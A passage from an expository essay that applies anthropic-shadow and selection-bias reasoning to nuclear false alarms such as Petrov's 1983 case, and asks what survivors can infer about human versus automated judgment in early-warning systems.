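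Thomas uses an example to distinguish harmless selection from misleading selection. A researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had chosen the ten at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, the same fact would be good evidence. Books of near-misses are like the first study, because their writers look for episodes that ended well and make a good story. The critics think the world's survival is more like the second study, because nobody selected this world for having survived.

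Secrecy distorts the answers to the two questions about alarms differently. Counting the hidden alarms that ended harmlessly would make a typical alarm look safer, as the American conference counts did. But secrecy can also make officers look better at catching false alarms than they were, since an army has more reason to hide an officer's mistake than an officer's success. Petrov's superiors kept his success quiet for years, so a case where an officer believed a false alarm might have stayed hidden much longer.

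A nuclear war started by mistake could also leave billions of people alive but destroy the warning centre and its logs, and kill the officer who had accepted the false report. Survivors might never learn that a mistake had started the war. The chance that a fatal misjudgment enters the record is therefore lower than the chance that people survive it.

### When the officer is wrong

These distortions affect the evidence about human judgment most directly through the officers who got it wrong. Let *e* be the chance that an officer endorses a false alarm, and *w* the chance that an endorsement leads to a war that nobody survives. Among the alarms that survivors can study, the share that an officer wrongly endorsed is

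*e*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *ew*)

This is Ćirković's formula again, with *e* in place of *P* and 1 − *w* in place of *Q*. If officers endorse 30 percent of false alarms and half of those endorsements end the world, survivors will find an error rate of about 18 percent, because worlds in which an officer was wrong are less likely to have survivors.

The formula gives the same result whether a human or a computer judges the alarms. If a computer had judged every alarm with the same error rate, and the same consequences had followed, the survivors would have found the same 18 percent. They might now credit a program with saving the world in 1983 and ask whether a human could have done as well. Tegmark draws the usual lesson from Petrov, that "if he had been a computer, he would have followed proper protocol" and might have started a war. That inference relies on one alarm that ended well and assumes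 that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. Tegmark's other arguments don't depend on survival. He thinks that leaders will feel fewer inhibitions if they can delegate a launch to a machine, and that officers can question a colleague's reasoning more easily than a program's.

The critics accept that the wrong officers are under-represented, but they deny that we should raise our estimate of the error rate because of it. If survivors study *n* alarms and find that officers wrongly endorsed *k* of them, the probability of that record is proportional to

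*e*ᵏ (1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ (1 − *w*)ᵏ

The best estimate of *e* is *k*/*n*, the observed share of mistakes. Only the mistakes provide evidence about *w*. If *k* is zero, the last factor in the expression equals one for every value of *w*, so a perfect record provides no evidence about what would have followed an error. We therefore cannot learn from Petrov's correct judgment whether the officers above him would have stopped a war. The 1978 Soviet case is better evidence on that point, because a radar site mistakenly sent a simulated Chinese attack up the chain as real and a higher centre cancelled the alarm.

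*w* was probably small for most alarms. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions, it was close to zero in 1983, and an officer who wrongly confirmed the attack would have survived and faced an inquiry. If *w* were 2 percent and the true error rate were 30 percent, survivors would see a rate of 29.6 percent. Secrecy probably hides far more human failures than the anthropic shadow does.

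The shadow would be much stronger for a machine that could launch missiles itself. Every false alarm it accepted would lead to a launch, so *w* could approach one, and the record seen by survivors would be almost perfect whatever the machine's error rate. Its makers could cite 20 years without a mistake, which the critics would count as real evidence, but weak evidence if the machine had faced only a few serious alarms. We can learn more from a human officer's record, even if it looks worse, because other people can catch the officer's errors before they lead to a launch.

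Survival can also be evidence for keeping the existing warning system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any warning system carries an annual risk of war of either 0.1 percent or 5 percent, and that the two are equally likely at first. Sixty years without a war raise the probability that the existing system is the safer kind to about 95 percent, while the probability for an untried replacement stays at 50 percent. Someone who believes that we learn nothing from survival must rate the two systems equally safe, and so loses one of the better arguments for caution about automation.

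The 95 percent would apply to the whole arrangement, including the people, the radars, the several command posts and the minutes available for checking. It doesn't show which of these kept the risk down. A government that kept its duty officers but planned to fire before radar data arrived would also be replacing the system that survived with an untried one.
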